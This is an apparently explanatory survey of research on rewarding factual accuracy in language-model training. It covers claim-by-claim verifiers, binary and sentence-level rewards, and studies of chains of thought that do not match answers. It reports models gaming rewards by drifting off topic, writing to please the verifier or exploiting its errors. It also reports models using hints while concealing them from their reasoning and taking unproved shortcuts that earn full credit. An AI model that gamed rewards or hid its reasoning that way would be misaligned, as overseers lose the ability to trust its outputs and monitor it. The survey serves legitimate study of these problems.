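A short factual answer is right, wrong or withheld, so a reward can give each outcome a fixed score. A long answer such as a biography may contain thirty claims, some true and some false, and no answer key lists them all. Researchers can check these claims one by one, as they do when evaluating models, and use the result as a training reward. Usually a search finds relevant documents, and a language model checks whether they support each claim. The same method can check claims in the chain of thought, which outcome rewards don't assess.

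### Precision, detail and relevance

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) explains why precision makes a poor reward on its own. A model can raise its score by saying little, because one true claim earns the same perfect precision as fifty and is far easier to produce. Rewarding the number of true claims creates another loophole, because a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article whatever the question. When the researchers, a team at Meta, asked a model in an early run who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

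Their reward combines three terms. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, then

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The first term is precision, the second rewards detail, and B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The 1 in T + 1 prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the reward for very short answers. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.5 on precision, while one with nine true claims out of nine scores 0.9.

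The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers and then trained it with GRPO. The table gives averages over six sets of open-ended questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
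| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main result comes from the model trained for precision and relevance. Its hallucination rate fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and it made 23% more supported claims. The paper presents a three-part reward, but this model was not rewarded for detail. Supported claims rose even under the precision reward alone, possibly because of the 1 in that reward's denominator. In these runs the model exploited the precision reward by drifting off the subject, and rewarding detail made the drift worse.

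When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. It also invented a founder and a yearly number of emergency visits, both of which the trained model left out.

Precision also improved without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning followed by DPO, on pairs of more and less accurate answers of similar length, reached 67.8% precision, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons. The main advantage of GRPO with the combined reward was that it kept answers useful.

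### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if a judge model finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. There is no partial credit, so a response with ten true claims and one false one earns 0, while "I don't know" earns 1.

The Washington team prefers this binary reward to a continuous score because partial credit rewards small changes that have little to do with accuracy. A model can raise its precision by adding vague, trivially true statements or accurate asides, without fixing its errors. Such changes don't raise the binary reward while any detected error remains. Looking for contradictions also reduces noise. If the search returns irrelevant documents, no response contradicts them, so all responses in the group get the same reward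 and GRPO gets no training signal from them.

The team trained Qwen3-8B with different rewards. In the table, VeriScore is the claim-by-claim precision check that the Meta team also used. AlpacaEval uses general requests and measures how often a judge model prefers each model's replies.

| Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
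| DPO for accuracy | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| GRPO, general quality score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward cut hallucinations in long answers by 39.3% and barely changed AlpacaEval scores. Rewarding general quality made long answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

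The comparison with VeriScore is less decisive than it looks. The VeriScore run had no relevance term, which had raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% in the Meta team's experiments. The Washington team also planned to stop training when any general benchmark dropped by more than 10%, but the VeriScore model it reports had dropped by 23% on AlpacaEval, so an earlier checkpoint might have compared better. A binary score is also not enough by itself. When the team converted VeriScore to pass or fail at 50% precision, the model still exploited the score's sensitivity to style. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared binary and continuous scores within one method and found the continuous score marginally better for the accuracy of individual claims.

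All-or-nothing scoring also creates a stronger incentive to say little. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, ten claims all pass 60% of the time and thirty only 21%. Adding a claim that might fail therefore always lowers the expected reward, but it lowers expected precision only if that claim is less reliable than the rest of the answer. "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer, so abstaining is never worse than answering, whereas under three-valued rewards it can be.

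The KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which helps stop its answers from becoming too short. In one experiment, the Washington team set the penalty's weight to 0.001 and the model wrote brief, uninformative answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. The team's main 8-billion-parameter model used the lower weight without this problem, so the safe setting probably varies between models.

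With a suitable penalty, the model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. When the prompt required an answer, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had learned which answers to withhold rather than new facts.

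### Errors of knowledge and errors of reading

A model that gets a birthday wrong from memory and a model that misreports a document in its prompt both hallucinate, but they need different evidence checks. Wang and colleagues built separate training data for the two problems:

- *Errors against a supplied text.* The model answers questions about web documents of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens, and a judge compares its claims with the document.
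- *Errors of stored knowledge.* The model answers open-ended questions rewritten from TriviaQA. The judge sees the source documents, but the model does not. The researchers chose questions that their starting model had answered correctly in some of eight attempts but not all, so that it had something to recall.

In both cases, an answer receives a reward of 1 only if the documents support every claim. Garbled or repetitive text lowers the reward by up to 0.2, and thin content lowers it by up to another 0.2. Wang and colleagues trained on all the data together, along with short questions and mathematics, so their results do not show whether training on one problem helps with the other.

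The table shows Qwen3-4B before and after training. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Test | Answers without error | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 47% → 79% | 84% → 93% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies from memory | 5% → 44% | 29% → 76% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Other topics from memory | 38% → 73% | 90% → 97% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

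The model dropped false claims on biographies and added a few true ones. On the other two tests, where most claims were already correct, it also lost many of its correct ones. The first column makes the biography results look better than they are, because a refusal counts as an answer without error and the model refused about 30% of those questions.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to discourage brevity. The first rewarded answers that a judge rated more informative than the original model's, but the number of claims hardly rose. They suspect that the judge kept rating the shorter answers higher because the original model's answers contained so many errors. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

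They also tested checking the chain of thought. Checking all of it improved answers about supplied texts but made answers from memory worse on one test, perhaps because the judge treated tentative guesses that the model later corrected as false claims. Having the model summarise its reasoning and checking only the summary gave more even results with less computation.

### FSPO: scoring each sentence

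Li and Ng designed Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) to penalise the particular sentences that are false, which a single score for the whole response can't do. Their verifier compares each sentence of the chain of thought with a given passage and scores it +1 if the passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither, as with "Wait, let me check." The reward for the response is

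R = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + average sentence score

FSPO computes each response's advantage as GRPO does, then reverses its sign for any sentence whose own score points the other way.

Suppose the question is which river flows through Mozart's birthplace, and the evidence states that he was born in Salzburg, which lies on the Salzach. One response correctly answers the Salzach, and the other answers the Danube. Each contains one true and one false sentence, so both have an average sentence score of 0. The reward is 1 for the correct response and 0 for the other, and in a group of two, their advantages are +1 and −1.

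| Sentence | Evidence score | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answer:* "Mozart was born in Vienna." | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| "The Salzach flows through his birthplace." | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| *Wrong answer:* "Mozart was born in Salzburg." | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| "Salzburg lies on the Danube." | −1 | −1 | −1 |

GRPO would reinforce the false birthplace because the answer happened to be right, and discourage the true one. FSPO corrects both.

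When the evidence supports or contradicts a sentence, it sets the direction of the update, and the response's overall reward affects only the size. Oddly, this means a false sentence in an exceptionally good response gets a larger penalty than the same sentence in an average one. Under Li and Ng's rule, if all responses in a group earn the same total reward, every advantage is zero, and reversing its sign leaves it at zero. This contradicts their claim that a checked sentence always has a nonzero advantage, which they use to argue that sentence scores free the policy from the confident errors in their third theorem.

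Three models trained on 2,000 factual questions with Wikipedia passages and on about 8,000 mathematics problems with ordinary rewards. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct responses before and after training.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
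| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains combine the effects of FSPO with those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Random guessing would score 50% on HaluEval's two-option questions, so the lowest starting scores may partly reflect trouble following the format. Li and Ng provide a better test of the method by comparing FSPO on the same data with plain GRPO and with a version that added the sentence scores to the reward but reversed no advantages. FSPO did better than both on HaluEval and MATH-500, although Li and Ng ran this comparison on only one model. HaluEval accuracy improved as the factual training data increased to 2,000 questions, but results with 4,000 and 8,000 were mediocre.

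### KnowRL: counting supported facts

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, also check the chain of thought, but their reward counts supported facts and ignores false ones. A model splits the reasoning into single facts, and a second model looks for support in Wikipedia. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward is

- 2, if the answer is correct
- −1 + min(supported facts ÷ 15, 1), if the answer is wrong

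Ren and colleagues introduced their fact-checking reward partly because outcome rewards reinforce lucky guesses based on false reasoning. But the fact check has no effect when the answer is correct, so a lucky guess still earns the full 2 points. A wrong answer earns −0.6 if its reasoning contains six supported facts and 0 if it contains fifteen or more. False statements don't lower this score, so a model can raise it by adding true ones, relevant or not.

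The improvements were small. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 1.9% to 4.6% on SimpleQA and from 11.2% to 13.9% on a Chinese version. Skywork-OR1-7B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, rose from 13.3% to 16.2% on the Chinese version but fell from 5.2% to 4.6% on SimpleQA.

Most of the distilled model's gain came from fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions. With the same fine-tuning but no fact reward, it scored 4.0% and 13.8%, so the fact reward added about half a point on one test and a tenth of a point on the other. Removing the reward for correct answers instead raised the scores to 6.2% and 14.6%. These differences are small and come from single runs, so they are weak evidence about which reward is best, but they give no reason to credit the fact reward with much of the improvement.

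### Resuming from the last supported sentence

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked with reasoning models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters that answer questions about a supplied text. They call reasoning "faithful" if the text supports it, whether or not it reflects the model's internal computation.

Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave a supported answer to 67% of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its chains of thought had no unsupported sentences. This share was 39% when counting only the sentences that most affected the answer. During ordinary GRPO training, the share of supported answers rose while the share of fully supported chains fell.

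The FaithRL method adds two corrections. In the first, when the verifier flags a sentence, the algorithm cuts the reasoning chain there and has the model continue from the supported part. The original and new chains share a beginning, so any difference in their rewards reflects what came after the cut.

The second correction scores sentences directly. If the answer is wrong, every token in the chain gets −1, so even true statements go unrewarded. If the answer is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one −1. A model could still collect reward by repeating a true statement, so the reward for a supported sentence drops by 0.2 if it closely resembles an earlier one, by 0.4 for the next repetition, and so on down to zero. A separate penalty discourages repeated phrases.

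The table gives averages over five sets of questions. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of answers that the text supports, and the second measures the overlap with the reference answer.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 / 44.9 | 81.3 / 60.2 | 90.1 / 69.3 |
| GRPO, answer reward | 77.3 / 38.7 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.8 / 69.9 |
| FSPO | 69.5 / 54.2 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 90.2 / 69.5 |
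| FaithRL | 79.8 / 62.3 | 83.5 / 65.1 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FaithRL scored best on both measures for every model. FSPO had little effect on the two Qwen3 models, though Li and Ng reported large gains in their own tests, which used bigger models and different questions.

Restarting the chain accounts for most of FaithRL's gain in supported answers. Without it, the smallest DeepSeek model scored only 67.2%, one percentage point above the untrained model, even with the sentence rewards and both repetition penalties in place. Removing the penalty for restating earlier content lowered the score by about two percentage points.

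Nie and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 write questions that exploited the false statements in a model's reasoning. On these questions, ordinary GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's rate of supported answers from 41% to 53%, although they argue that it leads to worse errors under such attacks. FaithRL raised the rate to 66%. Nie and colleagues had picked the questions that caused the untrained model the most errors, so almost any retrained model would probably have done better on them.

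### Errors, gaps and costs in the checks

Every method here depends on a verifier that makes mistakes. Nie and colleagues, who use the same verifier as Li and Ng (HHEM-2.1), compared it with human labels on 200 responses and found a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%. If these figures are for detecting unsupported sentences, about one flag in seven is wrong and the verifier misses about one unsupported sentence in six. A model can learn to exploit such mistakes during training. When the Washington team had its verifier give a 0–10 rating instead of a pass-or-fail verdict, the model learned to write in the styles that the verifier rated highly.

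Automatic tests can hide the problem if they miss the same errors as the verifier. The Meta team used different models for checking in training and in testing, but the same basic procedure. It didn't use human checkers because of the cost, which it estimates at about $4 per response.

When a search finds no evidence about a claim, a reward that rejects only contradicted claims can give full credit to an invention about a poorly documented person, while a reward that requires support penalizes true statements. Researchers reduce both errors by choosing well-documented questions. The Washington team dropped prompts with fewer than three documents, and Ren and colleagues dropped questions that matched no Wikipedia entry. But this filtering removes many questions about rarely mentioned facts, where training would be most useful.

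Checking can also take more computing power than the training itself. The original VeriScore program needed about two minutes per response. The Meta team cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. It used 32 high-end processors just for checking, as many as it used to update the model. The Washington team searches the web once per prompt before training begins and checks each response in a single pass, which is two to four times as fast as checking claims separately. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also prepares a checklist of facts for each question in advance. Training Qwen3-1.7B with FaithRL took 29 processor-hours overall, compared with 36 for ordinary GRPO, because the model wrote only about an eighth as much text.

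Caution transfers to new topics better than knowledge does. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA and other data, its wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 71% to 13%, but its correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. On TriviaQA itself, correct answers rose from 34% to 45%. The caution can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts omitted that instruction, the model did not decline any unanswerable questions.

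## When the reasoning and the answer do not agree

A chain of thought may not support the answer that follows it, even if every statement in the chain is true. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the reasoning arrives at X = −11 and the boxed answer is 10. An outcome reward depends only on the boxed answer. If 10 is correct, this response gets the same reward as one that derived 10 step by step, and training reinforces both.

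### How lucky answers get reinforced

Suppose a model writes 100 responses to a question with four options. In 40 of them the reasoning is sound, and 36 of those end with the right option. In the other 60 the reasoning is unsound and does no better than chance, so 15 of those also end with the right option. The 51 correct responses each earn a reward of 1, although 15 of them (29%) have unsound reasoning. GRPO gives all 51 the same advantage, +0.98, and gives the 49 wrong ones −1.02. Training therefore makes all the correct responses more likely, including those with unsound reasoning, and makes the four responses with sound reasoning but a wrong answer less likely.

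This does not mean that training favours bad reasoning overall. For every unsound chain that gets +0.98, three others get −1.02, so unsound chains average −0.52 and sound chains +0.78. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove the general result. Let α be the chance that a sound chain leads to the right answer, β the chance that an unsound one does, and p the share of chains that are sound. In a large group, the average advantages are

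sound chains: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

unsound chains: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever α is greater than β, the update makes sound reasoning more likely, even if the model seldom reasons soundly at first.

The proof treats all unsound chains as one category, but GRPO reinforces any habit that succeeds more often than the group's average. If some unsound chains used a shortcut that worked 60% of the time, and the average stayed near 51%, the shortcut would get an advantage of about +0.18. On a hard question that the model almost never reasons through correctly, the average is close to 25%, so GRPO would reinforce a shortcut that is only slightly better than chance.

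The theorem is also of little use for questions that the model can answer without its chain of thought. For these questions, α and β are about equal, so both averages are close to zero and the reward hardly affects whether the reasoning is sound. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β, and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

### Training on images and video

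Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which reads images and text, using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. They tested it on 500 questions from each of five visual reasoning benchmarks. A judge model extracted the conclusion of each reasoning chain and compared it with the boxed answer. The share of responses in which the two disagreed rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140, when training ended.

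Accuracy rose from 49.0% before training to 53.6% after it, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Almost all of the net gain came from correct answers that the reasoning did not support.

Lucky answers can explain only part of the increase. At the end of training, about 6% of all responses were inconsistent but correct, which leaves about 13% that were inconsistent and wrong, and so earned no reward. Answers seem to have become less dependent on the reasoning in general, whether or not this helped. The choice of reward still mattered. In a run with the same starting model, data and algorithm, Jia and colleagues added a reward for the better-reasoned of the correct responses, and inconsistency stayed low. A 3-billion-parameter version started with a higher rate of correct but inconsistent answers than the 7-billion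 one, but the rate rose in both.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of consistency on multiple-choice questions. The first is whether the answer follows from the chain of thought, as decided by a judge model. The second is whether the model still chooses the same answer when the chain is kept fixed and the answer options are shuffled. The starting model had already learned to reason by fine-tuning on worked solutions, and training it with GRPO moved the two measures in opposite directions.

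| Measure | Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer follows from the chain | MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% |
| Answer follows from the chain | MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Same answer after shuffling | MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling | VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% |
| Same answer after shuffling | TempCompass | 5.9% | 10.4% |

The drops in the first measure are small. Human experts who checked 50 responses per benchmark also found drops, from 88% to 82% and from 86% to 82%, but these amount to three and two responses. Huang and colleagues attribute the very low starting figures in the second measure to fine-tuning. The worked solutions often end with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)", and the model keeps choosing C after the options are reordered. GRPO reduced this dependence on letters but did not remove it.

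They also examined Video-R1-7B, another model trained with GRPO, on MMVU. In 2.5% of its responses, wrong reasoning led to a correct answer. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer was about seven times as common, at 18.4%.

*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained four Qwen vision models on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles, and collected about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training. GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning in each response agreed with its answer. Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often grew. It was lower on spatial questions, where a model can often see the answer directly, than on mathematics and puzzles.

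After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was inconsistent in 8% of its responses on the spatial benchmark and 16% on PuzzleVQA, a puzzle benchmark, while the oldest and smallest model reached 100% on PuzzleVQA. Cao and colleagues also count a reasoning chain that reaches no conclusion as inconsistent, so the 100% may come mostly from empty reasoning rather than contradictions. On MathVision, a mathematics benchmark, they report a rate of 15.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but their breakdown adds up to 61%, so that result is hard to use.

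On PuzzleVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer was right in about 78% of its inconsistent responses and 75% of its consistent ones. Because these success rates are so close, the outcome reward did not favor responses whose chain and answer agreed. Cao and colleagues showed that GRPO fails to remove inconsistency, but they did not report the models' inconsistency rates before any training, so it is unclear how much of it GRPO created.

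In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models on about 2,100 geometry problems, in some runs replacing every diagram with a blank image or a diagram from another problem. The model often had to make up the missing information to answer. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with their normal images.

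| Images during training | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Correct diagrams | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Random diagrams | 42.5% | 54.2% |

For the larger model, training with the wrong diagrams worked about as well as training with the right ones. Before training, the model solved 9.7% of the geometry problems with blank images, by luck or from the text alone, so some chains about imaginary figures received the full reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small portion of these chains contained correct textual reasoning, which training then strengthened. They did not measure whether the chains agreed with the answers, but their results show that rising accuracy under an outcome reward is not evidence that the model has learned to base its reasoning on the image.

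These four studies used models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and much of their data is multiple-choice. Vision models may also be able to bypass their reasoning more easily than other models, because the image is still available when they write the answer. Evidence from text-only tasks is scarcer.

### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 text-only tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic problems, and took two measurements before and after training.

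- *Causal importance.* They cut the chain short at each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full chain. The score is the average difference. A score of 0 means that the model had settled on the answer before it began to reason.
- *Sufficiency.* They removed the answer from the chain and gave the chain to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. If GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times, the chain counted as sufficient.

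Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17, roughly the half one would expect if the reward tended neither to raise nor to lower them. Sufficiency is also an imperfect measure of clarity, because a good chain of reasoning may refer to details in the question without repeating them.

On many of the tasks, the model did not need to reason in writing. Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models with the same settings to answer directly. These models did about 5 points better on average on tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, but the models that reasoned did 18 points better on tasks where at least one score ended high. On one low-scoring task, applying a series of operations to a matrix, accuracy improved during training even though the reasoning chains shrank to vague plans with no intermediate matrices.

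Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and scores that were low before training seldom improved. When Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, the same outcome reward raised causal importance to about 0.4 on eight tasks where it had fallen to about 0.05 without this step. The reward seems to have preserved and strengthened a useful habit of reasoning that the model already had, but it did not create that habit.

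The chain may also omit what determined the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

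The Anthropic team also followed a model through reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In a separate experiment, the reward accepted wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to exploit these hints on more than 99% of prompts, yet in five of the six environments they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

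Later studies are more encouraging about difficult tasks. A model can follow a hint that gives away the answer's letter without writing anything about it, because using the hint takes no work. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used hints that required several steps of working, and the chains almost always revealed them. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that longer chains were generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning at current scale had not materially reduced monitorability. These results, like those from the direct-answer models, suggest that chains are least informative when the model doesn't need them.

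### Shortcuts to the right answer

A model may depend on its reasoning without solving the problem in a way an examiner would accept. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, looking for solutions that replace an essential step with guessing, searching or an unproved formula. One model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck, recalled that the curve is a parabola, added "I've seen this", and received full credit.

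Between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of the answers that counted as correct relied on such shortcuts. Most of the recent models were near 20%. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the rate was 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

Three language models voted on whether each solution used a shortcut, but no model judged its own solutions. On 300 solutions labelled by scientists with doctorates, the panel agreed with the experts 75% of the time, missing 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagging 17% of the legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms. But with these error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions used one, so the low rates reported for the best models may be overestimates.

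The definition of a shortcut is also open to dispute. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near it until the product matched. The audit counts this as a shortcut because the search replaces a number-theoretic derivation. Yet the match proves the answer, since a whole number has only one prime factorisation.

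Ren and colleagues also told three of the models to solve problems rigorously or say that they could not. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined 22.5% of the problems, whereas before they had declined none. Many of the lost correct answers had evidently been to problems the models couldn't solve properly.

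The audit did not study training. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome rewards encourage shortcuts, because guessing an answer and checking it gets more reward on average than giving up. The same incentive favors guessing over saying "I don't know". The conjecture is plausible, but some of their own results fit it poorly. GPT-4.1, which had the highest shortcut rate, is not a reasoning model. Shortcuts also became less common from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 (49.5% to 37.0% of solutions) and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro (20.7% to 13.4%). Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. If outcome rewards were the main cause, other changes in training must have outweighed them in most of these releases. Ren and colleagues suggest a controlled training experiment as the next step.

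### Evidence that outcome rewards improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues tested their theorem on DAPO-Qwen-32B, a text-only model that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-32B using only reinforcement learning. Given enough attempts per problem, the base model matches the trained one at producing at least one right answer. Results like this made DeepSeek's researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds much ability. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model that checked each chain of reasoning several times. By this count, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts. Many of the base model's correct answers came from flawed reasoning.

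The advantage was much smaller on two easier mathematics benchmarks, which the untrained model could already solve within a few attempts. There was no advantage on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

They then repeated the training themselves and checked the model's reasoning along the way. Among responses with correct answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the first steps onward, the opposite of what Jia and colleagues saw in their vision model. But improvement was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. Once every response in a group has the correct answer, all advantages are zero, and an outcome reward can no longer correct the reasoning.

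Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, also found that the rate of correct answers with invalid reasoning was "extremely low" on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, for every model they tested. But when models had to criticise two responses and say which was better, they often picked the right one for poor reasons. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task.

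The two rates come from different checks. For mathematics, a judge model compared the solution with a reference solution. For the comparison task, the judge measured how closely the model's criticisms matched a person's, so a valid criticism that the person hadn't made could count as a flaw. The difference between the rates is probably too large for this to explain fully.

### The number of possible answers

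Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A random guess picks the better of two responses half the time, but unsound reasoning rarely produces the correct value of an integral. The table repeats the earlier calculation for questions with different numbers of possible answers, again assuming that 40% of chains are sound, that 90% of those reach the correct answer, and that unsound chains do no better than chance. Each AIME question has 1,000 possible answers, the whole numbers from 0 to 999.

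| Possible answers | Lucky share of correct answers | Average advantage, sound chains | Average advantage, unsound chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 29% | +0.78 | −0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | +1.12 | −0.75 |

When a question has two possible answers, almost half of the rewarded chains are unsound, and the pressure towards sound reasoning is less than half as strong as when there are a thousand. This could reconcile much of the conflicting evidence. Wen and colleagues' positive results come from a model trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, whereas many reports of growing inconsistency involve multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues note that some developers already remove multiple-choice questions from their training data or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. DeepSeek, however, kept some in R1's training.

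But counting the possible answers is not enough, because models don't guess at random. Few of the hard problems in Ren and colleagues' audit could be solved by chance, but a model can often narrow down the possible answers and test them. The researchers found more shortcuts on benchmarks where answers are easy to search for, such as whole numbers or the names of compounds, than on PHYBench, where the answer is a formula. The rate was 16% on PHYBench and 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They call this pattern suggestive, since the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

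Difficulty also matters, because a model that can solve a problem properly has little need to reach the answer by luck. MATH-500 is easy for current models, which may be one reason Wang and colleagues found so little invalid reasoning there. In the audit, the shortcut rate in mathematics was 0.5% on easy problems and 38% on competition problems, although both usually have many possible answers.

The size of the answer space does not explain Yu and colleagues' results either. They deliberately favoured tasks with more than two possible answers, and causal importance still declined on almost half of them, apparently because the model did not need the reasoning chain. To isolate the effect of answer format, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with answer options and one without, and compare their reasoning, but none of these studies did so.

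## Rewards for consistent and valid reasoning

Removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions makes lucky answers rarer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, trained a vision model on geometry problems with and without the options. Its accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points without them and by 5.6 with them, though they compared the reasoning only through examples. However, multiple-choice questions make up much of the training data for image and video models, and changing the format doesn't check the reasoning. Researchers have therefore added rewards for reasoning that agrees with the answer, or for steps that are valid in themselves.

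### Shuffling the options

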